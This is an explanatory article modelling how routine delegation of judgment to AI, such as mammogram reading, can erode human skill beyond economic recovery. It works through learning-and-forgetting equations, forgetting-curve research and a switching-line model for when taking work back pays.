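# Modelling when rational delegation to AI leads to irreversible loss of human judgment

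## What it means for delegation to become irreversible

Delegation to an AI means letting an AI system make a judgment that a person used to make, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether an applicant will repay a loan. People maintain their judgment mainly by using it, so each case given to the AI is one less chance to practise. Delegation becomes irreversible, in a loose sense, when people do not take the work back even after circumstances change to ones in which they would once have kept it. Economists and computer scientists began to model this risk in 2025 and 2026, drawing on much older work about learning, forgetting and automation.

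### A radiologist and a screening AI

Breast screening is a good example of how the problem arises, because the AI already does well there. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screens from five British services. The system flagged 54.1 percent of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), compared ordinary double reading with a scheme in which the AI alone passed low-risk scans as normal. Under that scheme, radiologists had 63.6 percent less work and the service found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it recalled 14.8 percent more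 women for further tests.

A radiologist's service, for example, might give the AI a larger share of her scans each year. Her *skill* (S) is how well she reads scans without the AI, on a scale where 1 is her full potential. *AI quality* (A) is how well the AI reads the same scans, on the same scale, so it can exceed 1. The *delegation share* (d) is the fraction of scans left to the AI. If all scans are equally hard, average output is (1 − d)S + dA. The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that a year of fully unaided work closes half the gap between her skill and her potential, and that a year of complete delegation reduces her skill by nearly a fifth.

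| Year | Delegation share (d) | Skill at start of year (S) | AI quality (A) | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.022 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.028 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.050 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.065 |

Every step in the table is *locally rational*, meaning it is the best choice by the measure and time horizon the service is using at that point, here the quality of this year's readings. Output rises each year while her skill falls by a quarter. The case for delegating also gets stronger, since moving a scan to the AI gains 0.10 in year 1 and 0.35 in year 5. The AI has not improved, so the extra gain comes entirely from her decline.

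*AI as Teammate* (2026) makes the same point about medical training, where each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they erode the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) attributes the problem in firms to bookkeeping. Output rises and the wage bill falls whether or not people are still learning, and management accounts don't record how long it would take to rebuild the skill, so a manager who reads them correctly will still miss the loss.

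The radiologist's story is a projection. Britain's screening programme still requires two human readers. In the United States, regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept fully autonomous systems, and radiologists spend less than half their time reading scans, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

**Lower long-run skill.** Suppose a rule fixes the delegation share at 0.5. The radiologist still practises on half her scans, and with the rates assumed above, her skill settles near 0.78. Average output starts at 1.05, drops below the old level of 1.00 after about sixteen months and ends near 0.94. If her skill had settled above 0.90, average output would have stayed above 1.00, so skill can fall without making results worse than before.

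Output can end up lower even when adopting the AI was worthwhile overall. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) calls this a *steady-state loss* and shows that even a decision-maker who foresees the erosion of skill may accept it for the sake of early gains. In this example, the service would have to discount future results at more than about 55 percent a year to accept the loss on output alone, though savings in reading time could justify it at a lower rate. The loss is also reversible here, since she regains half of the lost skill within a year if the service drops the rule and gives her all the scans again.

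**Practice would sometimes repair a loss of skill, but nobody chooses to repair it.** In year 5 of the table, the radiologist's skill has fallen to 0.75. The AI can get worse too. Kelly and colleagues found that it recalled 10.9 percent of women on a newer scanner model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3 percent on the older one. If AI quality drops from 1.10 to 0.90, a radiologist at the full skill level of 1.00 would keep the work. At 0.75, she is still worse than the AI, so the service continues to delegate.

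If she took every scan back, she would do worse than the AI for about sixteen months, and it would take a little over three years for her later results to make up for the early shortfall. A service that looks only one or two years ahead will never start giving scans back to her. Delegation is a *ratchet* when it continues in this way after conditions return to those under which the person would once have kept the work.

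Something close to this has happened in obstetrics, without AI. After the Term Breech Trial of 2000, many countries advised against vaginal birth for babies lying head up in the womb. Professional bodies in Britain, France and Canada have since returned to supporting it as an option, according to *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital*, though a 2015 review still found less death and illness among newborns after planned caesareans. By the time they did, practice had changed. *Women’s experiences of breech birth decision making* reports that many clinicians who would like to offer a vaginal breech birth no longer have the skill.

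Caesareans account for over 96 percent of British births in which the baby stays breech, but the skill of delivering these babies vaginally can be recovered. *The feasibility of team care* found that staff with extra training could attend most planned vaginal breech births, even at hospitals with very little experience of them. It is harder to tell how much of the 96 percent is due to lost skill, because many women and doctors would choose surgery however skilled the staff were.

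**Practice cannot repair every loss of skill.** It requires cases and, usually, someone who can tell the learner what went wrong. Suppose a year's work of 5,000 scans closes half the radiologist's gap, but only 50 scans a year still reach a human reader. Reading all 50 unaided every year for ten years would raise her from 0.75 to about 0.77. Or suppose the scans keep coming, but every colleague who could correct her has retired, and without correction she cannot improve past 0.75 however long she practises.

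Open hernia repairs are becoming scarce in Denmark. Rosenberg and Andresen (2026) report in *Who will repair the next open inguinal hernia?* that keyhole surgery has reduced the standard open operation to 19 percent of one-sided repairs. Of the 40 departments that still performed it in 2025, 18 did fewer than 20. The share of open repairs that needed another operation within two years rose from 2.35 percent around 2000 to 3.45 percent in 2021–2025, while the figure for the main keyhole method fell. Harder cases or different mesh may explain part of the rise. Denmark still had 1,654 open repairs in 2025, enough to give sixteen surgeons about a hundred each, which is roughly why Rosenberg and Andresen propose concentrating them in a few centres.

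*Introducing the North Water* describes how the Inughuit of north-west Greenland lost the bow, the kayak and the fishing spear over some two centuries of isolation. Reindeer and salmon were plentiful, so they had cases to practise on, but without teachers they did not shoot reindeer or know the tool for catching salmon. In the nineteenth century about sixteen migrants from Baffin Island arrived and taught them all three skills again. The loss lasted only until people with the knowledge arrived, so it seems right to call a loss irreversible only for a given group, with the teachers and cases within its reach.

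There is no sharp line between an irreversible loss of skill and one that could be reversed but never is. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume that people need some skill in order to learn more. In their equations, people with almost no skill improve so slowly through practice that recovery, though possible, takes longer than any institution plans for.

### What human judgment is worth when an AI is available

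Losing a skill matters only if the skill was useful. One use is as a *fallback* when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates AI's *capability*, how good its output is when it works, from its *reliability*, how often it works. A very capable system can still fail. If the screening AI fails on 2 scans in 100, the average loss from having a reader at 0.75 instead of 1.00 is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005 per scan. That is small compared with the 0.10 the AI adds on each scan it reads.

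The sum understates the harm if failures come all at once, as in an outage, or fall on the hard cases. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, that failures do tend to fall on hard cases. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the job takes more skill than usual even though the operator has had less practice.

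People also need judgment to check the AI's output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the result. Even skilled checkers can miss the AI's errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test on 60 mammograms in which radiologists working alone had 32 percent higher sensitivity than radiologists using AI on the cases where the AI had missed the cancer. The gap probably arose because the AI's wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists, not because their skills had faded, but it suggests that a useful check requires an opinion formed independently of the AI's.

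Bainbridge was more pessimistic about checking. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, operators can't verify its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Keeping people skilled enough to check is worthwhile only where their checks would catch errors.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that services must still be able to call on a second human reader for *cases outside the AI's range*, such as mammograms outside the system's approved use. The range can also shift unnoticed. When the researchers installed the system at two London services in 2023, they used a threshold based on scans from 2016. At one service, the system recalled 11.3 percent of women, against 3.8 percent for the first human reader, until the researchers reset the threshold.

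Much managerial judgment has no score that would reveal such a shift. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises a theoretical study of what the university's researchers call "epistemic de-skilling". They expect it mostly where managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut, but they have not measured it.

Finally, skill has *value to the worker elsewhere*. A radiologist can take her skill to another hospital, so the employer who decides how much she practises gets only part of the benefit of her keeping it. Singh and colleagues trace this problem to Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a competitive firm will not pay for training that is equally useful to its rivals. Skill also gives workers standing and self-respect. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would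 switch the process to manual.

Where none of these uses applies, losing the skill may do no harm. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, and it is hard to name anyone who is worse off for it. Sometimes no skill is lost. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It is not yet known whether AI will follow that pattern. A fall in S does harm only through one of the uses above.

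### Where the models come from

The idea that work produces skill as a by-product came into economics from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed per aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time a factory's cumulative output doubled. Kenneth Arrow built this *learning by doing* into a general theory of growth in 1962, on the premise that people learn by trying to solve problems and therefore only while they are working. The worry about delegating to AI follows from this premise, since people who hand over work also give up what they would have learned by doing it.

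Labour economists added that skill is a kind of capital that takes time and money to build and loses value when it goes unused. They call this loss *human-capital depreciation*.

Bainbridge argued that operators of automated plants lose physical skills and the ability to recall how the plant behaves when they don't use them, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of watching screens. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems, which need a human least often, might therefore need the most spending on training. The paper gives no quantitative account of how fast skill fades, how people decide what to hand over, or at what point they stop taking it back.

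A model can supply those quantities. The first step in building one is to describe how skill grows with practice and fades without it. The second is to specify the rule by which people choose what to delegate. The form of this rule affects the outcome greatly. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a fixed delegation share leads to a single long-run level of skill, whereas a share that responds to results can lead to either of two. Skill and choice together determine the thresholds beyond which people do not take delegated work back. The modeller needs these thresholds to identify which rates to estimate from data and which predictions could prove the model wrong. The decision about how much unaided practice to keep comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps.

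## Describing how judgment is gained, lost and regained

### Choosing which skill to follow

Reading a mammogram takes several skills. A radiologist *produces* an answer when she finds a suspicious patch herself. She *checks* an answer when she judges whether the AI was right to mark a patch. She decides *what matters* when she weighs, for example, the danger of a small, slow-growing tumour against the harm of treating it. If an AI reads every scan, she no longer practises producing answers. She may still get some practice at checking them, and her practice at deciding what matters need not decrease. A modeller who tracks a single number, S, has to decide which of these skills S represents.

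S should measure skill at producing readings if the hospital needs someone to read scans during an outage, and skill at checking the AI's readings if it needs someone to catch errors.

Caosun and Aral give two reasons why people who delegate to AI may lose skill at checking, even though delegation seems to give them more checking to do. First, checking depends partly on practice at producing. A seasoned programmer, for example, can spot mistakes in AI-written code largely because of years spent writing and debugging code by hand. Second, they cite research on workplace information systems, in which people checked a new system's output carefully at first but came to accept it passively as they grew used to it.

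A model can include this by giving each skill its own delegation share d, the fraction of cases on which that skill goes unpractised. Suppose the AI takes 80 percent of the scans, so d for producing is 0.8. Suppose also that the radiologist closely checks half of the AI's readings, and that reading a scan herself exercises the same judgment as checking one. She then practises checking on 60 percent of all scans, so d for checking is 0.4. If she gradually comes to check only one AI reading in twenty, d for checking rises to 0.76, although the AI still handles the same scans. Huang and Vishnoi's main model follows one skill, and they leave the separation of generating, reviewing and verifying to future work.

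### A baseline law

The simplest law that lets practice build a skill and delegation wear it away is

dS/dt = λ(1 − d)(1 − S) − φdS

The left side is the yearly rate at which skill changes. The term λ(1 − d)(1 − S) is the rate of learning, which grows with the share of cases the person still handles, 1 − d, and with the room left for improvement, 1 − S. A beginner therefore improves quickly, while someone near full potential hardly improves at all. With a learning rate λ of 0.3, a year of entirely unaided work closes about 26 percent of the gap between skill and potential.

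The term φdS represents forgetting, which increases with the share of cases delegated (d) and the current level of skill (S). With a forgetting rate φ of 0.1, a year of complete delegation removes about 10 percent of the skill.

The law makes some debatable assumptions. It assumes that someone who delegates half her cases forgets at half the speed of someone who delegates them all, though a few cases a week might be enough to prevent forgetting altogether. It also assumes that all cases teach equally well, which is false if the AI takes the easy scans and leaves her the puzzling ones. Finally, it uses λ to represent everything that makes practice instructive, including a supply of cases and someone to correct mistakes.

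If the delegation share stays fixed, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Setting dS/dt to zero gives the steady state:

S* = λ(1 − d) / (λ(1 − d) + φd)

With λ = 0.3, φ = 0.1 and d = 0.8, learning contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and forgetting 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so skill settles at 0.06/0.14, or 0.43. If φ is 0.04 instead, skill settles at 0.65. The same policy can therefore leave people with less than half or nearly two-thirds of their potential, depending on the forgetting rate, which few employers have measured.

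The relation between delegation and skill is also far from linear. With φ at 0.1, delegating half the cases leaves skill at 0.75, and delegating nine-tenths leaves it at 0.25. In the two patterns of checking described above, the radiologist who examines half the AI's readings keeps her checking skill at 0.82, while the one who examines one in twenty ends at 0.49.

Skill changes slowly. The gap between current skill and its steady state shrinks at the rate λ(1 − d) + φd, here 0.14 a year, so it halves about every five years. A radiologist who starts at a skill of 1.00 and delegates 80 percent of her scans falls to 0.93 after one year and 0.71 after five. A one-year study would therefore miss most of the eventual loss.

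Now suppose she takes all the scans back. With d at zero the forgetting term disappears, and skill follows

S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−λt)

where S₀ is her skill on the day she resumes and t is the number of years since. This rises towards 1 from any starting point. She needs 5.8 years to climb from 0.43 to 0.90, and someone who had lost the skill completely would need 7.7.

The same holds at any fixed delegation share. If two radiologists with very different histories now delegate the same fraction of their scans, the difference between their skills shrinks by a constant proportion each year until their pasts no longer matter. Under the baseline law, a ratchet must therefore come from people with less skill choosing to delegate more, rather than from the way people learn and forget. A loss that practice cannot repair has a separate cause, a collapse in λ.

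### Alternative laws

Published models use several variations on this law. In the table, λ is 0.3 and φ is 0.1 wherever the variation allows, and the third column assumes that the person delegates nothing while recovering.

| Change to the baseline law | Long-run skill at d = 0.8 | Years from skill 0.01 to 0.5 | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.43 | 2.3 | None |
| Learning and forgetting share one rate of 0.3 | 0.20 | 2.3 | None |
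| S(1 − S) multiplies both terms | 0.43 | 19 | Built in near zero |
| S + 0.01 multiplies learning only | 0.03 | 13 | Near-irreversibility built in |
| Skill fades towards a floor of 0.3 | 0.60 | Skill stays above 0.3 | Excluded by the floor |
| Relearning runs at twice the rate | 0.60 | 1.1 | None |
| The AI's answers teach a little | 0.53 | 2.3 | None |
| Two skills, with φ of 0.1 and 0.04 | 0.43 and 0.65 | 2.3 each | None |

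**One rate for learning and forgetting.** Caosun and Aral use a single rate for both processes, which simplifies long-run skill to 1 − d. Someone who delegates half the work ends at half of her potential. If people learn three times as fast as they forget, as in the example above, a single rate overstates the loss considerably. Caosun and Aral report that their qualitative results also hold with separate rates, which turn their law into the baseline one. Skill always recovers under either version, so the lasting losses in their model come from the decision-maker's choices.

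**Learning that requires skill.** Some modellers multiply the learning term by current skill, so that people with little skill learn slowly. This is plausible, since someone who can't tell a blood vessel from a tumour will learn little from another hundred scans. This assumption also changes what the model can show about irreversibility.

Huang and Vishnoi multiply both learning and forgetting by S(1 − S), where S is skill. At a fixed delegation share, this changes how fast skill approaches the baseline law's steady state but not the steady state itself. People still recover from any skill above zero, but each tenfold drop in the starting level adds nearly eight years to the recovery, and people who start at exactly zero never recover. They describe the factor as a geometric choice that keeps skill between 0 and 1, not as an empirical claim about how people learn.

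The factor slows forgetting too. With φ at 0.1 and everything delegated, a person would need about a thousand years to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, compared with 39 years under the baseline law. So although recovery from near zero is very slow in this law, hardly anyone would get there. (The years depend on holding λ and φ constant across laws. Anyone fitting the laws to data would estimate different rates for each, which would narrow the differences.)

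Park and colleagues multiply only the learning term, by S + 0.01, where the 0.01 represents what someone with no skill can still learn from teaching. Skill then drops almost to zero when forgetting outpaces the fastest possible learning, which at these rates happens once people delegate more than three-quarters of their cases. At a delegation share of 0.8, skill settles at 0.03, compared with 0.43 without this factor. The calculation includes no choices that depend on skill, so the collapse comes from the form of the learning term alone.

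Park and colleagues attribute the irreversibility in their model to this multiplication, so it is an assumption, not a finding. They also overstate how much the multiplication slows recovery. They estimate that recovery takes around 1/(0.01λ), or 333 years when λ is 0.3. That would be right if people kept learning at their initial rate, but in the same equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Starting from zero, people regain half of their potential in about fifteen years. If the 0.01 were 0.1, they would need between seven and eight years. The loss is therefore reversible in the model, though fifteen years is longer than most employers would wait.

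The assumption also fits poorly with how quickly taught beginners can improve. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, followed medical students with no surgical experience who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The course cut the time they needed for a set of twelve stitches by a median of 26 minutes. The students already had steady hands and some knowledge of anatomy, so perhaps they didn't start near zero. If so, that is also a problem for the multiplicative laws, because few adults who lose a professional skill lose all the abilities related to it.

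Huang and Vishnoi's general model lets skill fade towards a default level, or floor, instead of zero, though their main analysis sets that level to zero. Adding a floor of 0.3 to the baseline law raises long-run skill at d = 0.8 from 0.43 to 0.60. A floor also removes most of the trap in a multiplicative law, because it keeps skill above the levels where learning nearly stops.

The medical evidence on whether skill loss has a floor is contradictory. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites one review in which practitioners never lost a skill completely between four months and two years after training. It cites another that reported complete loss among orthopaedic trainees who learned keyhole shoulder surgery on a simulator and then went six months without practising it. Neither period is long enough to show where a skill would level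 off after a decade of delegation. Until there is evidence over that timescale, a floor remains an assumption that makes a model's results more reassuring, while multiplicative learning is an assumption that makes them more alarming.

**Learning from the AI's answers.** People may learn from reading good answers. Huang and Vishnoi represent this with a term that pulls skill towards the AI's quality whenever people delegate. If b is the yearly strength of the pull, someone who delegates everything ends with a skill of bA/(b + φ) instead of zero. With b at 0.05 and A at 0.9, that is 0.30. Learning from the AI therefore raises the bottom level, but any forgetting prevents it from restoring full skill.

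The term also lowers the skill of anyone who is better than the AI, so an expert would lose skill by reading slightly inferior answers, on top of what she loses by not practising. A modeller who finds that implausible can switch the term off whenever S exceeds A. If the AI is better than any human, the modeller also has to stop the term from raising S above 1, or people will end up above their own potential.

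The size of b probably depends on what people do with the answers. Caosun and Aral cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who delegated coding tasks to AI learned least. Those who stayed mentally engaged with the AI's help learned more, but still less than people who had no AI.

*Surgery and technical skill decay* describes surgical skill as having several parts that fade at different rates. Park and colleagues note a similar split among airline pilots, who kept their hand-flying skills well but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. The largest set of data is in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after thirteen.

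A manager who watches how fast people work therefore sees only the smaller part of the loss. The simplest way to correct for this in a model is to write one baseline law for each component. Each component still recovers with practice, so having several skills does not by itself make the loss irreversible.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) links the skills. Reasoning ability contributes to the growth of knowledge, and knowledge supports reasoning. The model represents the strength of AI as a change in those links. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears.

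The equations do generate that sudden loss, but Jolakoski and colleagues choose the direction and size of AI's effect, and with the opposite signs people in the model improve. Without AI, people in the model return over decades to a single stable state, wherever they start. The model contains no delegation share, so it can't show whether people would choose to go back. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

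Only the linked law creates two lasting outcomes at a fixed delegation share for people who start with some skill, although some of the others make recovery very slow.

### The shape of forgetting

Under the baseline law, unused skill fades exponentially, so people lose the same fraction of what remains each year. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since 1880, when Hermann Ebbinghaus finished experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of up to 31 days. He measured *savings*, the share of the original learning time that he saved when relearning a list.

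Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the only subject, over some 70 hours. When relearning the material, Ebbinghaus had saved 58 percent of the original learning time after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days, so his forgetting slowed sharply after the first 20 minutes. Dros's results followed much the same curve, except that his savings fell to 4 percent after 31 days.

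Murre and Dros fitted several equations to these results and to those of two earlier German subjects. A single exponential fit the data far worse than the alternatives in every case. The alternatives included a *power function*, in which the rate of forgetting slows as time passes, and the sum of two exponentials, one fading fast and the other slowly.

Part of this pattern may come from averaging. If several people each forget exponentially but at different rates, the fast forgetters account for the early drop and the slow ones for the long tail, and their average looks like a power function. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an experiment on the sense of balance, shows this effect. When the researchers fitted each person's data separately, the power function's error was on average 31 percent larger than the exponential's, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one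 curve to all the data.

The same paper cites an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people learning skills, in which an exponential fit more than 80 percent of individual learning curves better than a power function did. This supports the baseline law's account of learning more directly than its account of forgetting. Even one person's results can be an average. Murre and Dros point out that Ebbinghaus knew the syllables at the ends of each row better than those in the middle, so his results combine stronger and weaker memories.

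Averaging across people doesn't fully explain why the power function fits better. In *Between the lines*, a study of how people remember a story, the function accounted for more of the variation in individual results as well as in the group's, though each person supplied only a few data points.

How well people learned the material may also affect how they forget it. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024) cites work by Fisher and Radvansky in which memory for poorly learned material declined as a power function, while memory for well-learned material declined in a straight line, by the same amount in each period. The proposed explanation is that people who know something well can reconstruct missing pieces from what they still remember. An experienced radiologist has surely learned her material well, so she might lose little at first and then a growing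 share of what is left. But the paper's 916 sets of results cover memory for facts and events and exclude skills such as riding a bicycle, while reading a scan involves some of both.

The shape of the forgetting curve makes little difference over one year but a large difference over five. Suppose a test finds that people keep 75 percent of a skill after a year without using it. If forgetting is exponential, they will have 24 percent after five years. If skill instead follows the power function (1 + t)^(−a), with t in years and a chosen to match the same test, they will have 48 percent. If skill declines in a straight line, they will have none left after four years.

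The baseline law can't represent a power function as it stands, because φ would have to depend on how long ago the person last practised. Two exponentials are easier to include. The modeller splits the skill into a part that fades quickly and a part that fades slowly, and writes a baseline law for each. Over a few years the slow part behaves much like a floor. Whichever shape is right, someone who delegates nothing is still certain to recover, because they have no forgetting term. The shape affects how soon people who delegate fall below the level at which they would still choose to take the work back.

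Nobody can yet say which decay curve is right for professional judgment. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that 81 percent of the studies it reviewed measured retention only to evaluate a teaching method. Few were designed to isolate skill decay, and data on experienced physicians were sparse. A modeller who uses an exponential curve for convenience should at least rerun the model with a fast and a slow component.

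### Relearning and what savings measure

Ebbinghaus's savings, the study time saved when relearning material, may reflect only what people still remember, even though they appear to show that people relearn faster than they learn. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that savings reflect only what is still remembered when memory grows by the same amount with every second of study.

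Suppose a list takes L seconds to learn and a fraction f of the memory survives the delay. The learner has to rebuild only the missing part, which takes L(1 − f) seconds. The savings are then f, although the learner worked at the same speed both times. Ebbinghaus's results fit this assumption well. Murre and Chessa used it to predict his relearning times from the amount he had studied the day before, without adjusting any parameter, and accounted for 99.75 percent of the variation.

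Under the baseline law, learning slows as people approach their potential, so someone who keeps half of a skill saves less than half of the time when relearning it. If a person with λ at 0.3 climbs from 0 to 0.90, falls to 0.45 and climbs back to 0.90, the first climb takes 7.7 years and the second takes 5.7, a saving of 26 percent. Only a saving above 26 percent would be evidence that this person relearns at a higher rate.

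The stitching study by Schildt and colleagues suggests that relearning can be much faster than that, at least for some parts of a skill. They tested 25 of the students again after a year without practice. The students had kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed, 68 percent of their reduction in errors and 60 percent of their gain in quality rating. When they repeated the task after about five minutes' rest, their speed returned to its end-of-course level, after a single attempt lasting around half an hour. The quality rating recovered only one of the two points it had lost.

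Some of that rebound may have come from warming up rather than relearning. The students warmed up with six stitches before the original tests but not before the test a year later, so part of what looked like forgetting could have been the lack of a warm-up, in which case they had less to relearn. Any test of a faded skill also gives people practice at it, so *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends that researchers separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test.

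If relearning is faster than learning for the first time, the baseline law needs a second, higher learning rate that applies whenever people are below the highest level they once reached. At twice the ordinary rate, the radiologist would climb from 0.43 to 0.90 in 2.9 years instead of 5.8, which makes taking the work back considerably more worthwhile. A trainee who has worked with the AI from the first day never had the skill, and so would have to learn at the ordinary rate throughout.

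## Finding the point at which taking work back no longer pays

Under the baseline law, anyone who stops delegating recovers, so permanent loss of judgment has to come from the choice not to stop. The model below illustrates that choice and is cruder than any of the published ones. The radiologist either reads every scan herself or leaves every scan to the AI. AI quality (A) stays constant, and she picks whichever option gives more total output, with future output discounted.

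### Deriving the switching line

She discounts the future at a rate r, so a unit of output t years from now counts as e^(−rt) today. A steady output of 1 a year forever is then worth 1/r.

If she works unaided from skill S, her output falls short of 1 by 1 − S at the start. Practice shrinks the shortfall at the rate λ, and discounting shrinks its importance at the further rate r, so all her future shortfalls add up to (1 − S)/(r + λ). Working unaided is therefore worth

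1/r − (1 − S)/(r + λ)

Delegating gives A every year and is worth A/r. Setting the two equal and multiplying by r gives the AI quality at which she is indifferent:

A*(S) = 1 − (1 − S)r/(r + λ)

The *switching line* marks, for each level of skill, the point where the better choice changes from working unaided (below the line) to delegating (above it). The line equals 1 for an expert and slopes down as skill falls, which divides the possible cases into three zones.

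If A is above 1, the AI reads better than she ever could, and she should delegate however skilled she is. If A is below the line for her current skill, she should take the work back, even if she reads worse than the AI at first. The ratchet operates only between the line and 1, where the choice depends on her past. Given the same AI, an expert would keep the work, but someone who has lost skill would not take it back, even though with enough practice she would read better than the AI.

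She only needs to compare working unaided forever with delegating forever, because no mix of the two beats the better one. Whichever is better today will be better by a wider margin after a year of doing it, since practice raises her skill and disuse lowers it. Splitting the scans between herself and the AI doesn't help either, as long as A is below 1 and all scans are equally hard, because she gives up part of the AI's output without getting the full benefit of practice.

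A rearrangement of the same condition is often easier to use. She should take the work back if

r < λ(1 − A)/(A − S)

Here 1 − A is what she eventually gains each year by returning, and A − S is what she gives up at the start. In the screening example, where a year of practice closed half her gap (a λ of 0.69), her skill had fallen to 0.75 and AI quality had dropped to 0.90. Returning is worthwhile there at any discount rate below 0.46. If only 50 scans a year reached a human reader instead of 5,000, λ would be a hundredth as large and the discount rate would have to be below 0.005. Loss that practice can't repair is the limiting case, because as λ approaches zero, the line falls to A* = S and nobody returns unless she is already better than the AI.

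### Five years away from the work

Suppose the radiologist has delegated everything for five years and forgets at a rate φ of 0.1. Her skill is now e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Whether she should take the work back depends on how fast she relearns and how far ahead the decision-maker looks, which the discount rate represents. *The Capability Transfer* gives two plausible rates in its version of the Caosun and Aral model, 0.33 for a manager whose results are judged over three years and 0.10 for the worker.

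The table gives the switching line for several lengths of absence. Taking work back is worthwhile only if AI quality is below the figure shown.

| Years without practice | Skill (S) | λ = 0.3, r = 0.1 | λ = 0.3, r = 0.33 | λ = 1, r = 0.1 | Today's output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
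| Never practised | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

After five years, the worker and her manager disagree about whether she should go back to reading scans if the AI's quality is between 0.79 and 0.90. With an AI of quality 0.85, she would do worse than the AI for a little over three years after going back, and her later results would take nearly eight years in all to make up for the early ones. At a discount rate of 0.10, going back is worth 9.0 against 8.5 for continuing to delegate, but at 0.33 it is worth 2.4 against 2.6. Both the worker and her manager are right, given how much each cares about the future.

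At one extreme, a person who looks only at today's output has her line at A* = S. She takes work back only if she can already beat the AI, and the middle zone runs from 0.61 to 1. At the other extreme, a person who gives next decade's output the same weight as today's has her line at 1 for every level of skill. She always takes work back when A is below 1, and there is no ratchet for her.

The line depends only on the ratio of r to λ. A manager with r = 0.33 whose staff relearn at λ = 1 therefore has almost exactly the same line as a worker with r = 0.10 who relearns at λ = 0.3. Making relearning three times faster does as much to make taking work back worthwhile as making the manager more patient by dividing r by three, and it may well be easier to arrange.

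A fixed end date works much like a high discount rate. If the radiologist doesn't discount at all but will retire in five years, the line at a skill of 0.61 is 0.80, close to the manager's. An older radiologist may reasonably refuse to take back work that an equally skilled and patient younger colleague would want.

The bottom row of the table also covers a trainee who has used the AI from her first day. With λ at 0.3 and her manager's discount rate of 0.33, it would be worth having her learn to read scans unaided only if AI quality were below 0.48. An expert in the same department would not delegate the work to any AI with quality below 1.

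### Forgetting sets the deadline

The forgetting rate φ doesn't appear in the switching line. Forgetting determines how much skill she has lost by the time she considers taking work back, and relearning speed and the horizon then determine whether doing so is worthwhile.

Forgetting does determine how long she has before the return stops paying. For a given AI quality, the lowest skill from which she would still go back is

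1 − (1 − A)(r + λ)/r

Suppose an AI better than any human takes over the scans, and its quality later drops without warning to 0.95 and stays there. With λ at 0.3 and r at 0.1, she takes the work back only if her skill is still above 0.80. Her skill falls to that level after 2.2 years at φ = 0.1 and after 5.6 years at φ = 0.04.

Changing the other two rates also moves the deadline. With φ back at 0.1, a manager with a discount rate of 0.33 would stop wanting her to take the work back after one year. If she relearned at λ = 1 and the discount rate stayed at its lower value, the deadline would be eight years away. For an AI of quality 0.70, there would be no deadline at λ = 0.3 and r = 0.1, because 0.70 is below the line even at zero skill.

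Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, started from quite different assumptions and found that the two rates play the same separate roles. In his model, people in a large population work either with AI or without it, and their skill follows the baseline law. Nobody plans ahead, but from time to time each person compares results with a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy whoever is doing better.

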